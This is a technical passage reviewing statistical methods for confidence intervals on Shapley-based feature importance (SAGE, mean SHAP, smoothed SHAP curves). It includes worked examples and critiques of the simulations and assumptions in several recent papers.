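The influence function follows from those of the individual $v(S)$. If $v(S)$ is the reduction in squared error, its influence function is

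$$\big(Y - E[Y]\big)^2 - \big(Y - E[Y \mid X_S]\big)^2 - v(S).$$

A Shapley value is a weighted sum of the values $v(S)$, so its influence function is the same weighted sum of their influence functions. As with LOCO, the regression errors must shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, but now for every subset, which is hard to satisfy with thousands of regressions.

The scores would also change if the analyst drew different subsets. Williamson and Feng prove that the large-sample variance of the estimated scores, multiplied by $n$, is

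$$\text{variance of the influence function} + \frac{n}{m} \times \text{variance from drawing subsets}.$$

If $m$ grows in proportion to $n$, both error terms shrink at the same rate. Drawing many more subsets would make the second term negligible but wouldn't reduce the first. As with the total Sobol index, the first term vanishes when a feature has zero importance, so the test for zero importance splits the data.

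They tested the intervals on 1,000 simulated datasets at each of five sample sizes. The data had 200 features, of which only three affected the outcome directly. With boosted trees and twice as many subset draws as cases, coverage rose toward 95% as the sample grew from 500 to 4,000 cases. The test for zero importance rarely detected features that mattered only through correlation, especially in small samples, because their importance is close to zero.

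In a second application, Williamson and Feng used 37 features to predict which of 4,000 intensive care patients would die in the hospital. The rank correlation between their importance scores from boosted trees and from neural networks was 0.71, compared with 0.37 for average absolute SHAP values. One would expect SHAP values to agree less, because they describe the fitted model rather than the population. The confidence intervals were wide.

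They fitted models for only 119 distinct subsets, which took two hours, but the weights they state would normally produce many more. With 37 features, only about a quarter of the draws would contain a single feature or all but one, and most of the rest would be distinct. Their algorithm calls for at least as many draws as cases, and 4,000 draws would give about 3,000 distinct subsets. They must have used fewer draws, or concentrated them more heavily on the smallest and largest subsets. If they concentrated the draws, the scores might not estimate Shapley values. An analyst should not count on 119 models being enough.

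### Confidence intervals for a fitted model

Gnasso's method estimates conditional SAGE for a known $f$ by sampling the missing features. The analyst divides the data into three folds and, for each fold, fits a Gaussian copula to the other two. For each case in the fold, the analyst adds the features in 30 random orders and estimates how much closer each feature brings the conditional expectation to $f$. A feature's score is the average of these estimates over all cases, and its standard error is the standard deviation across cases divided by $\sqrt n$.

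Each conditional expectation $\hat v$ is an average over 20 draws, and its sampling error biases the squared error $(f - \hat v)^2$ upward. As with conditional permutation, averaging over $B$ draws multiplies every score by $1 + 1/B$, so with 20 draws a true score of 4 becomes 4.2. In Gnasso's simulation with 500 cases, an error of 0.2 would lower the coverage for that score from 95% to about 89%, and coverage would fall further with more cases.

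To remove the bias, Gnasso splits the draws into two batches of ten, with averages $\hat v_a$ and $\hat v_b$, and uses

$$(f - \hat v_a)(f - \hat v_b)$$

in place of the square. The sampling errors of the two batches are independent, so they cancel on average. An analyst with an accurate sampler could get the same correction by dividing the score by $1 + 1/B$.

Errors in the fitted copula cause a separate bias, but it is small if the copula is nearly right. Gnasso's proof doesn't bound this bias tightly enough, because it relies on the size of the error in $\hat v$. The identity for squared loss gives a tight enough bound, because the loss rises only by the square of that error.

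Gnasso used 500 cases to test the intervals on $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, with two further features that $f$ ignores. When all the features were independent, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of 100 runs. The method also kept the false positive rate at 5% for an unimportant feature, even though the influence function is zero for such a feature, possibly because the random draws add variation. The table shows the coverage in a second study, with 60 runs at each level of correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$.

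| Correlation | Coverage for $X_1$ | Coverage for $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

### Why the intervals are too narrow

Gnasso attributes the low coverage to near-collinearity. On this account, when two features are nearly identical, errors in the copula have such large effects that the terms the theory neglects matter. Gnasso compares this to weak overlap, where an estimate relies on combinations that rarely occur.

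The copula errors are too small to support this explanation. With 500 cases, each copula is fitted to about 333, and the typical error in the estimated correlation is about 0.01. If only $X_2$ is known, the correct prediction of $f$ is $2.8x_2$. An estimated correlation of 0.89 instead of 0.9 changes it to $2.78x_2$, which raises the expected squared error by 0.0004. By comparison, the interval for $X_1$ extends almost 0.6 in each direction.

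When Gnasso increased the sample from 500 to 2,000 cases, the standard deviation of the estimates for $X_1$ fell only from 0.51 to 0.46, although the effects of copula errors should also shrink as the sample grows. The reported standard error fell from 0.29 to 0.15, so coverage became worse.

The random orders are a more likely cause. At a correlation of 0.9, $X_1$ adds $(2 + 0.9)^2 = 8.41$ when it comes before $X_2$ and $4(1 - 0.81) = 0.76$ when it comes after. Its true score is the average, 4.585. If 18 of the 30 orders put $X_1$ first, the expected estimate would be 5.35. Gnasso's formula doesn't index the orders by case, which suggests all cases in a fold share the same 30. If they do, more cases can't remove this error, and the standard error doesn't include it because it measures only variation between cases.

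The size of the error is easy to work out, although Gnasso's paper doesn't do so. Across random orders, the contribution of $X_1$ has a standard deviation of $(8.41 - 0.76)/2 = 3.825$. If each of the three folds uses its own 30 orders, the average over all 90 has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{3.825}{\sqrt{90}} \approx 0.40,$$

whatever the number of cases. The table adds the variance from the orders to the squared standard errors that Gnasso reports, and compares the predictions with the results of 50 runs.

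| Cases | Reported standard error | Predicted standard deviation | Observed standard deviation | Predicted coverage | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

Shared orders therefore account for nearly all of the missing variation. Coverage was good with independent features because $X_1$ then adds 4 in every order, so sharing orders leaves out no variation.

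The match is less close in the running example, which Gnasso also simulated. The same calculation predicts coverage of about 0.87 for $X_1$ and 0.82 for $X_2$, but Gnasso observed 0.77 and 0.70 in 60 runs. Chance could explain some of the difference, but another source of error may contribute.

Gnasso compared 15, 30 and 60 orders and found little difference, but the features were independent, so this check couldn't have revealed the problem. Gnasso also notes that the error from random orders becomes negligible when there are at least as many orders as cases, but none of the simulations met this condition.

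If shared orders are the main cause, several changes would help. The analyst could draw new orders for each case, so the error would average out over cases and appear in the standard error. Pairing each order with its reverse would put $X_1$ before $X_2$ exactly half the time. With only five features, the analyst could use all 32 subsets instead of random orders. The standard error could instead include a term for the random orders, like the term for random subsets in Williamson and Feng's variance formula.

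For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends scoring the correlated features as a group, using a bootstrap to estimate the variance, or fitting a more flexible copula. Grouping would remove the dependence on order, and a bootstrap would include that dependence in the variance estimate if each resample used new orders. A more flexible copula would help only if the Gaussian copula were wrong.

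### When the copula is wrong

Gnasso also tested a case where the Gaussian copula was wrong because $X_1$ and $X_2$ were more closely related at low values than at high ones. Coverage was 80% for $X_1$ and 88% for $X_2$. These features are strongly dependent, so the random orders probably lowered coverage here too, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the wrong copula.

A theorem in the paper bounds the bias from a wrong copula in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The bound is too loose to be very useful. If the predictions lie between $-M$ and $M$, no score can exceed $M^2$, but the bound is at least $8M^2\sqrt{2D}$. It is therefore informative only when $D$ is below about 0.008, roughly the divergence that results from ignoring a correlation of 0.12.

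Gnasso applied the method to boosted-tree models of concrete strength and California house prices, each with eight features. All 16 features had scores significantly different from zero, even after correction for multiple tests. This is unsurprising, because a feature has zero conditional importance only if it adds no information about the prediction to any subset of the others. Few features meet that condition in correlated data, so the size of a score is usually more interesting than whether it differs from zero. The standard errors of the scores may be too small in the housing data, where features such as latitude and longitude are strongly correlated.

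### Combining sites that record different features

All these methods assume the analyst has every feature for every case. In a study across several hospitals, some may never perform a particular test, so their records lack an entire block of features.

Filling in missing values changes the dependence between features, and therefore their scores. Suppose that in the running example a hospital doesn't record $X_1$, and the analyst replaces it with its best prediction from $X_2$, which is $0.8X_2$. The two features now carry identical information, and each gets a conditional SAGE score of 1.28, whereas the true score of $X_1$ is 2.72. A better prediction method wouldn't help, because $0.8X_2$ is already the best prediction.

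Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*, start with an estimate from a site that has all the features, without filling in missing values elsewhere. The error of this estimate is approximately the average of the influence function over that site's cases. Other sites can't compute the influence function, but they can use the features they have to compute quantities that correlate with it, called control variates. If the average of a control variate at the complete site differs from its average at the other sites, the complete site's sample is probably unrepresentative, and the analyst can adjust the estimate to correct for this.

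The benefit depends on how strong that correlation is and how much data the other sites have. For example, if the quantity explains 90% of the influence function's variance and the other sites have nine times as many cases as the complete site, the standard formula for control variates gives a variance of $1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.19$ times the original. In Li and colleagues' simulations, mean squared error was 3 to 8 times lower than with the complete site alone, and 2 to 3 times lower than with filled-in values. On air quality and clinical data, it was about 3 to 7 times lower than with the complete site alone.

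The adjustment requires that, given certain shared features, the outcome and the remaining features have the same distribution at each site as in the target population. Li and colleagues screen out sites that appear to violate this condition. In simulations, the screening detected 82% of moderately different sites and all of the strongly different ones, so a moderately different site can still pass the screening and bias the scores.

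Li and colleagues use the marginal expectation, but their method also works with the conditional expectation if the analyst can estimate it. They draw subsets at random, which adds an error of order $m^{-1/2}$ for $m$ draws. Data from more hospitals can't reduce that error, so the analyst has to increase the number of subsets along with the number of cases.

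## Estimating marginal importance when the regression function is unknown

Analysts usually rank features for a whole population by averaging the absolute values or the squares of each feature's SHAP values, and several feature-selection programs do the same. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, construct confidence intervals for both averages and write that no earlier method did so. They use marginal expectations, partly because these have a causal interpretation, and they estimate the averages for the regression function $\mu_0$ rather than for a fitted model.

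Let $\phi_j(x)$ be the marginal SHAP value of feature $j$ for $\mu_0$ at the input $x$. The function $\phi_j$ is the feature's SHAP curve. In the running example, $\mu_0(x) = 2x_1 + x_3$ and the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 0.8. The SHAP curve of $X_1$ is $2x_1$, so its mean squared SHAP is 4 and its mean absolute SHAP is $2\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 1.60$. Both means are zero for the unused feature $X_2$.

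### Why plugging in a fitted model fails

Suppose the analyst fits $\hat\mu(x) = 1.9x_1 + x_3$. Its SHAP curve for $X_1$ is $1.9x_1$, which gives a mean squared SHAP of 3.61 instead of 4. If $\Delta$ is the error in the curve, the error in the average is

$$E\big[(\phi_j + \Delta)^2\big] - E\big[\phi_j^2\big] = 2E[\phi_j\Delta] + E[\Delta^2].$$

Here the two terms are −0.40 and 0.01. The first is proportional to the error in the curve, so it would be negligible only if the curve converged faster than $n^{-1/2}$. Even a correctly specified parametric model doesn't converge that fast. With 10,000 cases, the plug-in estimate's apparent standard error would be about 0.05, so a 95% interval would end near 3.71. Resampling the cases with the same fitted model wouldn't help, because every resample would use the same wrong curve.

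Unlike LOCO and conditional SAGE, mean squared SHAP doesn't compare minimized losses, so it needs an explicit correction.

### Correcting the curve and the regression function

Whitehouse and colleagues treat the SHAP curve as a nuisance function with its own estimate, $\hat\phi$. They then take two independent cases, $(X, Y)$ and $(X', Y')$. The first is the case to explain, and the second supplies the values of the missing features. With $w(S)$ for the Shapley weights, the explanation based on this one background case is

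$$\psi_j(x, x'; \mu) = \sum_{S \not\ni j} w(S)\big[\mu(x_{S \cup j}, x'_{\text{rest}}) - \mu(x_S, x'_{\text{rest}})\big].$$

Its average over $X'$, with $\mu = \mu_0$, is the SHAP curve. In the running example, $\psi_1 = 2(x_1 - x_1')$. The score for mean squared SHAP is

$$\hat\phi(X)^2 + \underbrace{\hat\gamma(X)\big\{\psi_j(X, X'; \hat\mu) - \hat\phi(X)\big\}}_{\text{curve correction}} + \underbrace{\hat\alpha(X')\big\{Y' - \hat\mu(X')\big\}}_{\text{outcome correction}}.$$

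The function $\gamma = 2\phi_j$ is the slope of the square, so it gives how much a small change in the curve changes the target. If $\hat\mu$ is right but the analyst has separately learned the curve as $1.9x_1$, the curve correction averages 0.38 and raises the estimate from 3.61 to 3.99. The remaining error of 0.01 equals the curve's mean squared error.

If the curve came from $\hat\mu = 1.9x_1 + x_3$, however, the curve correction averages zero, because the two estimates agree with each other and are wrong together. Only real outcomes can reveal the mistake. The residual $Y' - \hat\mu(X')$ averages $0.1x_1'$, and the outcome correction weights it by how much an error in $\hat\mu$ at that input would change the target:

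$$\alpha(x) = \sum_{S \not\ni j} w(S)\big[\gamma_{S \cup j}(x)\,\omega_{S \cup j}(x) - \gamma_S(x)\,\omega_S(x)\big], \qquad \omega_S(x) = \frac{p(x_S)\,p(x_{\bar S})}{p(x)},$$

where $\gamma_S(x) = E[\gamma(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. The density ratio $\omega_S$ appears because $\psi_j$ evaluates the model at mixtures of two cases, while outcomes exist only for real ones.

For $X_1$ in the running example, the sum simplifies to

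$$\alpha(x) = 2x_1 + (2x_1 - 1.6x_2)\,\omega(x),$$

where $\omega$ is the density ratio for $X_1$ and $X_2$. With the estimated curve in place of the true one, the outcome correction averages 0.38 and the estimate is again 3.99. But the weights are very uneven. A residual at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ gets a weight of about 2.2, while one at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$ gets about 120.

Each split of the features into two groups has its own ratio. There are 15 such splits for five features and 524,287 for 20. The analyst doesn't have to estimate every ratio separately, because $\alpha$ is the function that minimizes $E[\alpha(X')^2 - 2\gamma(X)\psi_j(X, X'; \alpha)]$, and a flexible model can learn it directly. This saves computation but doesn't remove the large weights.

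### Averaging over pairs of cases

The estimate averages the score over all pairs of cases, using each pair in both directions, so that each case is explained once and serves as background once. Statisticians call such an average a U-statistic. A sample of 1,000 cases has 499,500 pairs, but these overlap and carry far less information than that many independent observations. In large samples, the estimate behaves like an average of $n$ terms, one per case. With $\theta$ for the target, its influence function is

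$$\phi_j(X)^2 + \alpha(X)\big\{Y - \mu_0(X)\big\} + \Lambda(X) - 3\theta,$$

where $\Lambda(x) = E[\gamma(X')\psi_j(X', x; \mu_0)]$ is the case's effect as background for the others.

For the interval to be valid, the analyst must estimate the nuisance functions on separate data, and the error of $\hat\phi$ must shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. The product of the errors in $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\alpha$ must also shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, and so must the product of the errors in $\hat\phi$ and $\hat\gamma$.

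Whitehouse and colleagues add a condition that is harder to check. The error of $\hat\gamma$ times the error of $\hat\mu$ must also shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$ when the error of $\hat\mu$ is measured at mixtures of two cases, where models tend to be least accurate. If the density ratios are bounded, accuracy on real cases guarantees accuracy on mixtures. Otherwise, the theory requires a stricter measure of accuracy on real cases, such as the average fourth power of the error, which gives more weight to rare large errors.

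### The kink in the absolute value

Mean absolute SHAP is the more common summary, but it is harder to estimate because the slope of $|u|$ jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, where it is undefined. If a feature has no effect for half the population, the estimated curve for those people takes tiny values with arbitrary signs, and the corrections are then multiplied by those signs.

Whitehouse and colleagues replace $|u|$ with the smooth function

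$$|u|\tanh(\lambda|u|),$$

which is close to $\lambda u^2$ near zero and close to $|u|$ elsewhere. With $\lambda = 10$, it turns 0.01 into 0.001, 0.1 into 0.076 and 0.5 into 0.49995. Its slope is near zero where the curve is near zero, so the sign of the estimate hardly matters there. (The main text's formula for this slope omits a square that the appendix includes.)

Smoothing makes the score too small, so $\lambda$ has to grow with the sample. The required rate depends on how many cases have SHAP values close to but not equal to zero. If the density of $|\phi_j(X)|$ at small $t > 0$ is at most proportional to $t^{\delta - 1}$, the bias is of order $\lambda^{-(1+\delta)}$. A curve that crosses zero with nonzero slope, like $2x_1$, has $\delta = 1$. In the running example, the bias is about $0.16/\lambda^2$, or 0.0016 when $\lambda = 10$, while the standard error with 10,000 cases would be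 at least 0.012.

To make the bias negligible when $\delta = 1$, $\lambda$ must grow faster than $n^{1/4}$. But a larger $\lambda$ bends the function more sharply near zero, which magnifies errors in the curve. The error of $\hat\phi$ must therefore shrink faster than $\lambda^{-1/2}n^{-1/4}$, or about $n^{-3/8}$ for the smallest suitable $\lambda$. With 10,000 cases, $n^{-3/8}$ is about 0.03, compared with 0.1 for the $n^{-1/4}$ rate that mean squared SHAP requires. A curve that touches zero without crossing it, as $x^2$ does, has $\delta = 1/2$ and requires the faster rate $n^{-5/12}$. Cases with a SHAP value of exactly zero cause no smoothing bias, so the method allows a feature to be irrelevant for part of the population.

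### A feature that is irrelevant for everyone

If $\mu_0$ does not depend on the feature, $\phi_j$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are zero everywhere, and so is the influence function, as with LOCO. Whitehouse and colleagues propose "clipping the variance from below", but their formula takes the minimum of the estimated variance and a constant $c$, which would cap the variance at $c$ rather than keep it from falling below $c$.

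If the correlation in the running example were 0.4 and the noise variance 1, the influence function for $X_1$ would have a variance of about 61. With 1,000 cases, the correct 95% interval would extend 0.48 in each direction. Taking the minimum with $c = 1$ would shrink this to 0.06, and the interval would contain the true value only about 20% of the time. For an irrelevant feature, the minimum would leave the variance estimate unchanged, so the estimate would still shrink, which is the problem the proposal was meant to fix.

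As the paper describes, taking the maximum leaves the interval unchanged if the variance exceeds $c$ and makes it conservative if the variance is smaller. If the feature is irrelevant, the interval covers zero with a probability approaching 1. Taking the maximum also reduces power. Suppose the features are independent, the noise variance is 1, and a feature with a linear effect has a mean squared SHAP of 0.05. With 1,000 cases and $c = 1$, taking the maximum lowers the chance that the interval excludes zero from about 94% to 20%.

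$c$ also has no natural value, since the variance depends on the outcome's units. Recording house prices in dollars instead of thousands of dollars multiplies the variance by a trillion.

### Learning the curve

The method needs a good estimate of the SHAP curve. Training a model with squared error to predict $\psi_j(X, X'; \hat\mu)$ from $X$ over many pairs of cases estimates the SHAP curve of $\hat\mu$, including its mistakes. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss for each subset of features. Each term multiplies the residual $Y - \hat\mu(X)$ by a density ratio and by the candidate curve's value at a mixture of the two cases.

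With this term, small errors in $\hat\mu$ or the ratios have no first-order effect on the learned curve. One part of the curve's mean squared error then depends on how flexible the curve model is, and another depends on the product of the errors in $\hat\mu$ and the ratios. To save time, the analyst can sample the subsets at random.

They tested this loss on five correlated Gaussian features and an outcome that combined sines, interactions and noise. They used neural networks for both $\hat\mu$ and the curve, and measured the error in one feature's SHAP curve at 200 points, averaged over six runs. The corrected method consistently did better than the uncorrected one. Training both networks on all the data also helped, especially in small samples, although the theory requires separate data for each.

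| Method | Mean squared error, 500 cases | Mean squared error, 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, data split in half | 1.745 | 0.288 |
| Corrected, all data used for both networks | 0.681 | 0.141 |

The table compares methods that differ in both respects, so the correction accounts for only part of the gap. The experiment also favored the correction, because the features were Gaussian and the method computed the density ratios from a Gaussian formula.

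Whitehouse and colleagues report no experiment on the coverage of their confidence intervals, and the learning results give some reason for concern. As the sample grew from 500 to 20,000 cases, the corrected method's root mean squared error fell roughly as $n^{-0.21}$. Given the variation between runs, this is consistent with $n^{-1/4}$ but much slower than the $n^{-3/8}$ that mean absolute SHAP typically needs.

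At 20,000 cases, the curve's error alone would bias mean squared SHAP by about −0.141. For the standard error to be as large as that bias, the influence function would need a standard deviation of about 20, which seems unlikely for a function of this size. Better-tuned models might do better, but the experiment doesn't show that 20,000 cases are enough for five features.

### How much correlation the intervals allow

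The theory assumes that, for every density ratio $\omega_S$, $E[\omega_S^q]$ is finite for some $q$ above 2. Whitehouse and colleagues call this a "mild regularity assumption" but don't work out how much correlation it permits. A short calculation gives a limit of 0.5 for two Gaussian features, the same as for Verdinelli and Wasserman's decorrelated score.

Take two standard Gaussian features with correlation $r$, which may be positive without loss of generality. The ratio of the product of their densities to their joint density is

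$$\omega(x) = \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\exp\left(\frac{r^2(x_1^2 + x_2^2) - 2r\,x_1x_2}{2(1 - r^2)}\right).$$

Since the joint density times $\omega$ is the product density, $E[\omega^2]$ equals the average of $\omega$ over independent features:

$$E[\omega^2] = \frac{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}{2\pi}\int\!\!\int \exp\left(-\frac{(1 - 2r^2)(x_1^2 + x_2^2) + 2r\,x_1x_2}{2(1 - r^2)}\right)dx_1\,dx_2.$$

This is a Gaussian integral. The matrix of its quadratic form has determinant $(1 - 4r^2)/(1 - r^2)$, so for $r$ below 0.5 the result is

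$$E[\omega^2] = \frac{1 - r^2}{\sqrt{1 - 4r^2}}.$$

When $x_1 = t$ and $x_2 = -t$, the exponent is $-t^2(1 - 2r)/(1 - r)$, which is zero for every $t$ at $r = 0.5$ and grows with $|t|$ at higher correlations. Rare combinations then get so much weight that the integral is infinite. The same calculation for other powers shows that $E[\omega^q]$ is finite exactly when $q < 1/r$. At a correlation of 0.4, moments below 2.5 exist, so the assumption holds, but at 0.8 only moments below 1.25 exist.

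The table shows how the standard error for $X_1$ in the running example changes with the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$, given 1,000 cases and noise variance 1. The true mean squared SHAP is always 4. The last column assumes the partially linear form $\mu_0(x) = \beta x_1 + h(x_2, x_3)$.

| Correlation | $E[\omega^2]$ | Standard error, no assumed form | Standard error, partially linear |
|---|---|---|---|
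| 0 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 1.14 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 1.40 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.45 | 1.83 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.49 | 3.82 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | infinite | infinite | 0.28 |

Correlation up to about 0.4 increases the standard error only slightly, but beyond that the standard error rises steeply. An analyst might not notice, because the estimated standard error is finite in every sample. That estimate would depend heavily on which unusual cases were in the sample.

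The problem also affects $X_3$, although it is independent of $X_1$ and $X_2$. Its SHAP curve involves predictions that combine one case's $X_1$ with another's $X_2$, so its outcome correction contains the same ratio. A single pair of Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.5 or more therefore violates the assumption for the whole analysis.

Many weak correlations can do the same. When several Gaussian features are split into two groups, the relevant correlation is the highest one between any weighted sum of one group and any weighted sum of the other. If ten features all have the same pairwise correlation and are split into two groups of five, that pairwise correlation must be less than $1/6$. With 50 features split evenly, the limit is $1/26$, or about 0.04. Correlations of this size are common in economic and medical data.

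Free permutation importance has the same difficulty. Khan and colleagues simulated a Gaussian feature whose true importance was 8 whether its correlation with another feature was 0 or 0.9. At 0.9, however, an influence-function correction would use a density ratio with no finite variance.

Real features are rarely Gaussian, and some other distributions have finite moments. Two balanced binary features that agree with probability $q$ have $E[\omega^2] = 1/(4q(1-q))$, which is 2.8 at 90% agreement and 25 at 99%. Continuous features with natural limits also have bounded ratios if their joint density stays above some positive minimum for every combination within those limits. If some combinations are impossible, the ratio isn't defined there and the method doesn't apply.

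Even when $E[\omega^2]$ is finite, it can be too large for the weighted estimate to be useful. If the two Gaussian features have a correlation of 0.8 and only values within two standard deviations occur, $E[\omega^2]$ is roughly 550. By the usual rule for weighted averages, 1,000 cases then have an effective sample size of about two. If an analyst imposes these limits by discarding extreme cases, the target also changes to importance in a narrower population.

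Assumptions about the form of $\mu_0$ help more. In a partially linear model, the SHAP curve of feature $j$ is $\beta(x_j - E[X_j])$, so its mean squared SHAP equals the decorrelated score, $\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$, and estimating it requires no density ratio. Other additive models don't require one either, but if correlated features interact, the score again depends on rare combinations of their values.

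Estimating conditional targets does not require density ratios. Gnasso emphasizes that the influence function for conditional SAGE has no density in a denominator. Gnasso also describes the nuisance function in Whitehouse and colleagues' method as a regression function, but this omits the method's density ratios, which are the harder part to estimate when features are correlated.

### Single cases and smoothed curves

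*Shapley Curves* (Miftachov, Keilbar and Härdle, 2022) smooths over nearby cases to give an interval for one person's SHAP value rather than for a population average. Whitehouse and colleagues present this as inference on the SHAP curve, but its target is the conditional SHAP value, since $v(S) = E[Y \mid X_S = x_S]$. For $X_1$ at $(1, 1, 0)$ in the running example, the conditional value is 1.2, while the marginal value is 2.

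Miftachov and colleagues compare two estimators. One fits a separate regression for every subset of features. The other fits a single regression with all the features, then averages its predictions over estimated conditional distributions. Both estimators converge as fast as any method can for smooth functions, and both are approximately normal with the same variance. The second has a larger bias, because the amount of smoothing needed for the regression with all the features is too much for the smaller subsets.

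A Shapley value at a point $x$ includes $\mu_0(x)$ itself, so an estimate of it can't converge faster than a regression on all $d$ features. For functions with two derivatives, the best rate is $n^{-2/(d+4)}$. At that rate, halving the error takes about 11 times as many cases with three features and 128 times as many with ten. For a population average, it takes four times as many.

The normal approximation also works poorly in small samples, so Miftachov and colleagues recommend a wild bootstrap. It creates artificial outcomes by multiplying each residual by a random number and adding the result to the fitted value. Their version also reproduces the errors of the regressions on smaller subsets. These errors become negligible in theory but affect the variance in samples of realistic size. Miftachov and colleagues report good coverage in simulations.

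Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2025), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, recover the $n^{-1/2}$ rate by changing what they estimate. They study which features explain differences in a treatment's effect, and show that the method extends to ordinary outcomes. Instead of the curve's value at $x$, they estimate

$$E\big[K(x, X)\,\phi_j(X)\big],$$

where the kernel $K$ gives more weight to cases near $x$. Every observation contributes to this average. Like Miftachov and colleagues, they use conditional expectations, so correlated features don't introduce density ratios.

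With a suitable kernel, such as a Gaussian one on a bounded region, different curves always have different smoothed versions. The smoothed curve is therefore zero only if the original is zero, so a test of no importance applies to both. Whitehouse and colleagues instead describe the smoothing as projecting the curve onto a restricted class of functions, and warn that the projection may be far from the true curve.

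An interval for the smoothed curve is less informative about the original curve, because smoothing nearly erases rapid changes. For evenly spread data and a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 0.2, smoothing shrinks $\sin(5\pi x)$ by a factor more than 100 times as large as the factor for $\sin(\pi x)$. A large rapid effect and a tiny gradual one could look about the same size after smoothing.

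The test also avoids the vanishing influence function. A squared importance is flat at zero, so its first-order error disappears there, but the curve is not flat at zero. Morzywołek and colleagues compare the overall size of the estimated smoothed curve with a bootstrap distribution, and they need no arbitrary constant like $c$.

The simulations used 1,000 datasets for each setting, with five features, up to 2,000 cases and correlations up to 0.8. The test controlled false positives, but its power was low in small samples. The method from *Variable importance measures for heterogeneous treatment effects*, which uses squared importance, had too many false positives. It detected gradual effects less often than the kernel test but rapidly changing effects more often.

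They also analyzed 597 previously infected people in a COVID-19 vaccine trial. The Shapley version of their measure indicated that country and antibody level before vaccination were important for the vaccine's effect on later antibody levels.

Smoothing the marginal SHAP curve in the same way would give a test for irrelevant features without a floor on the variance. It wouldn't make correlated features easier to handle, because the outcome correction would still contain every density ratio. The correction would have the same form as before, with $K(x, X)$ in place of $\gamma(X)$.
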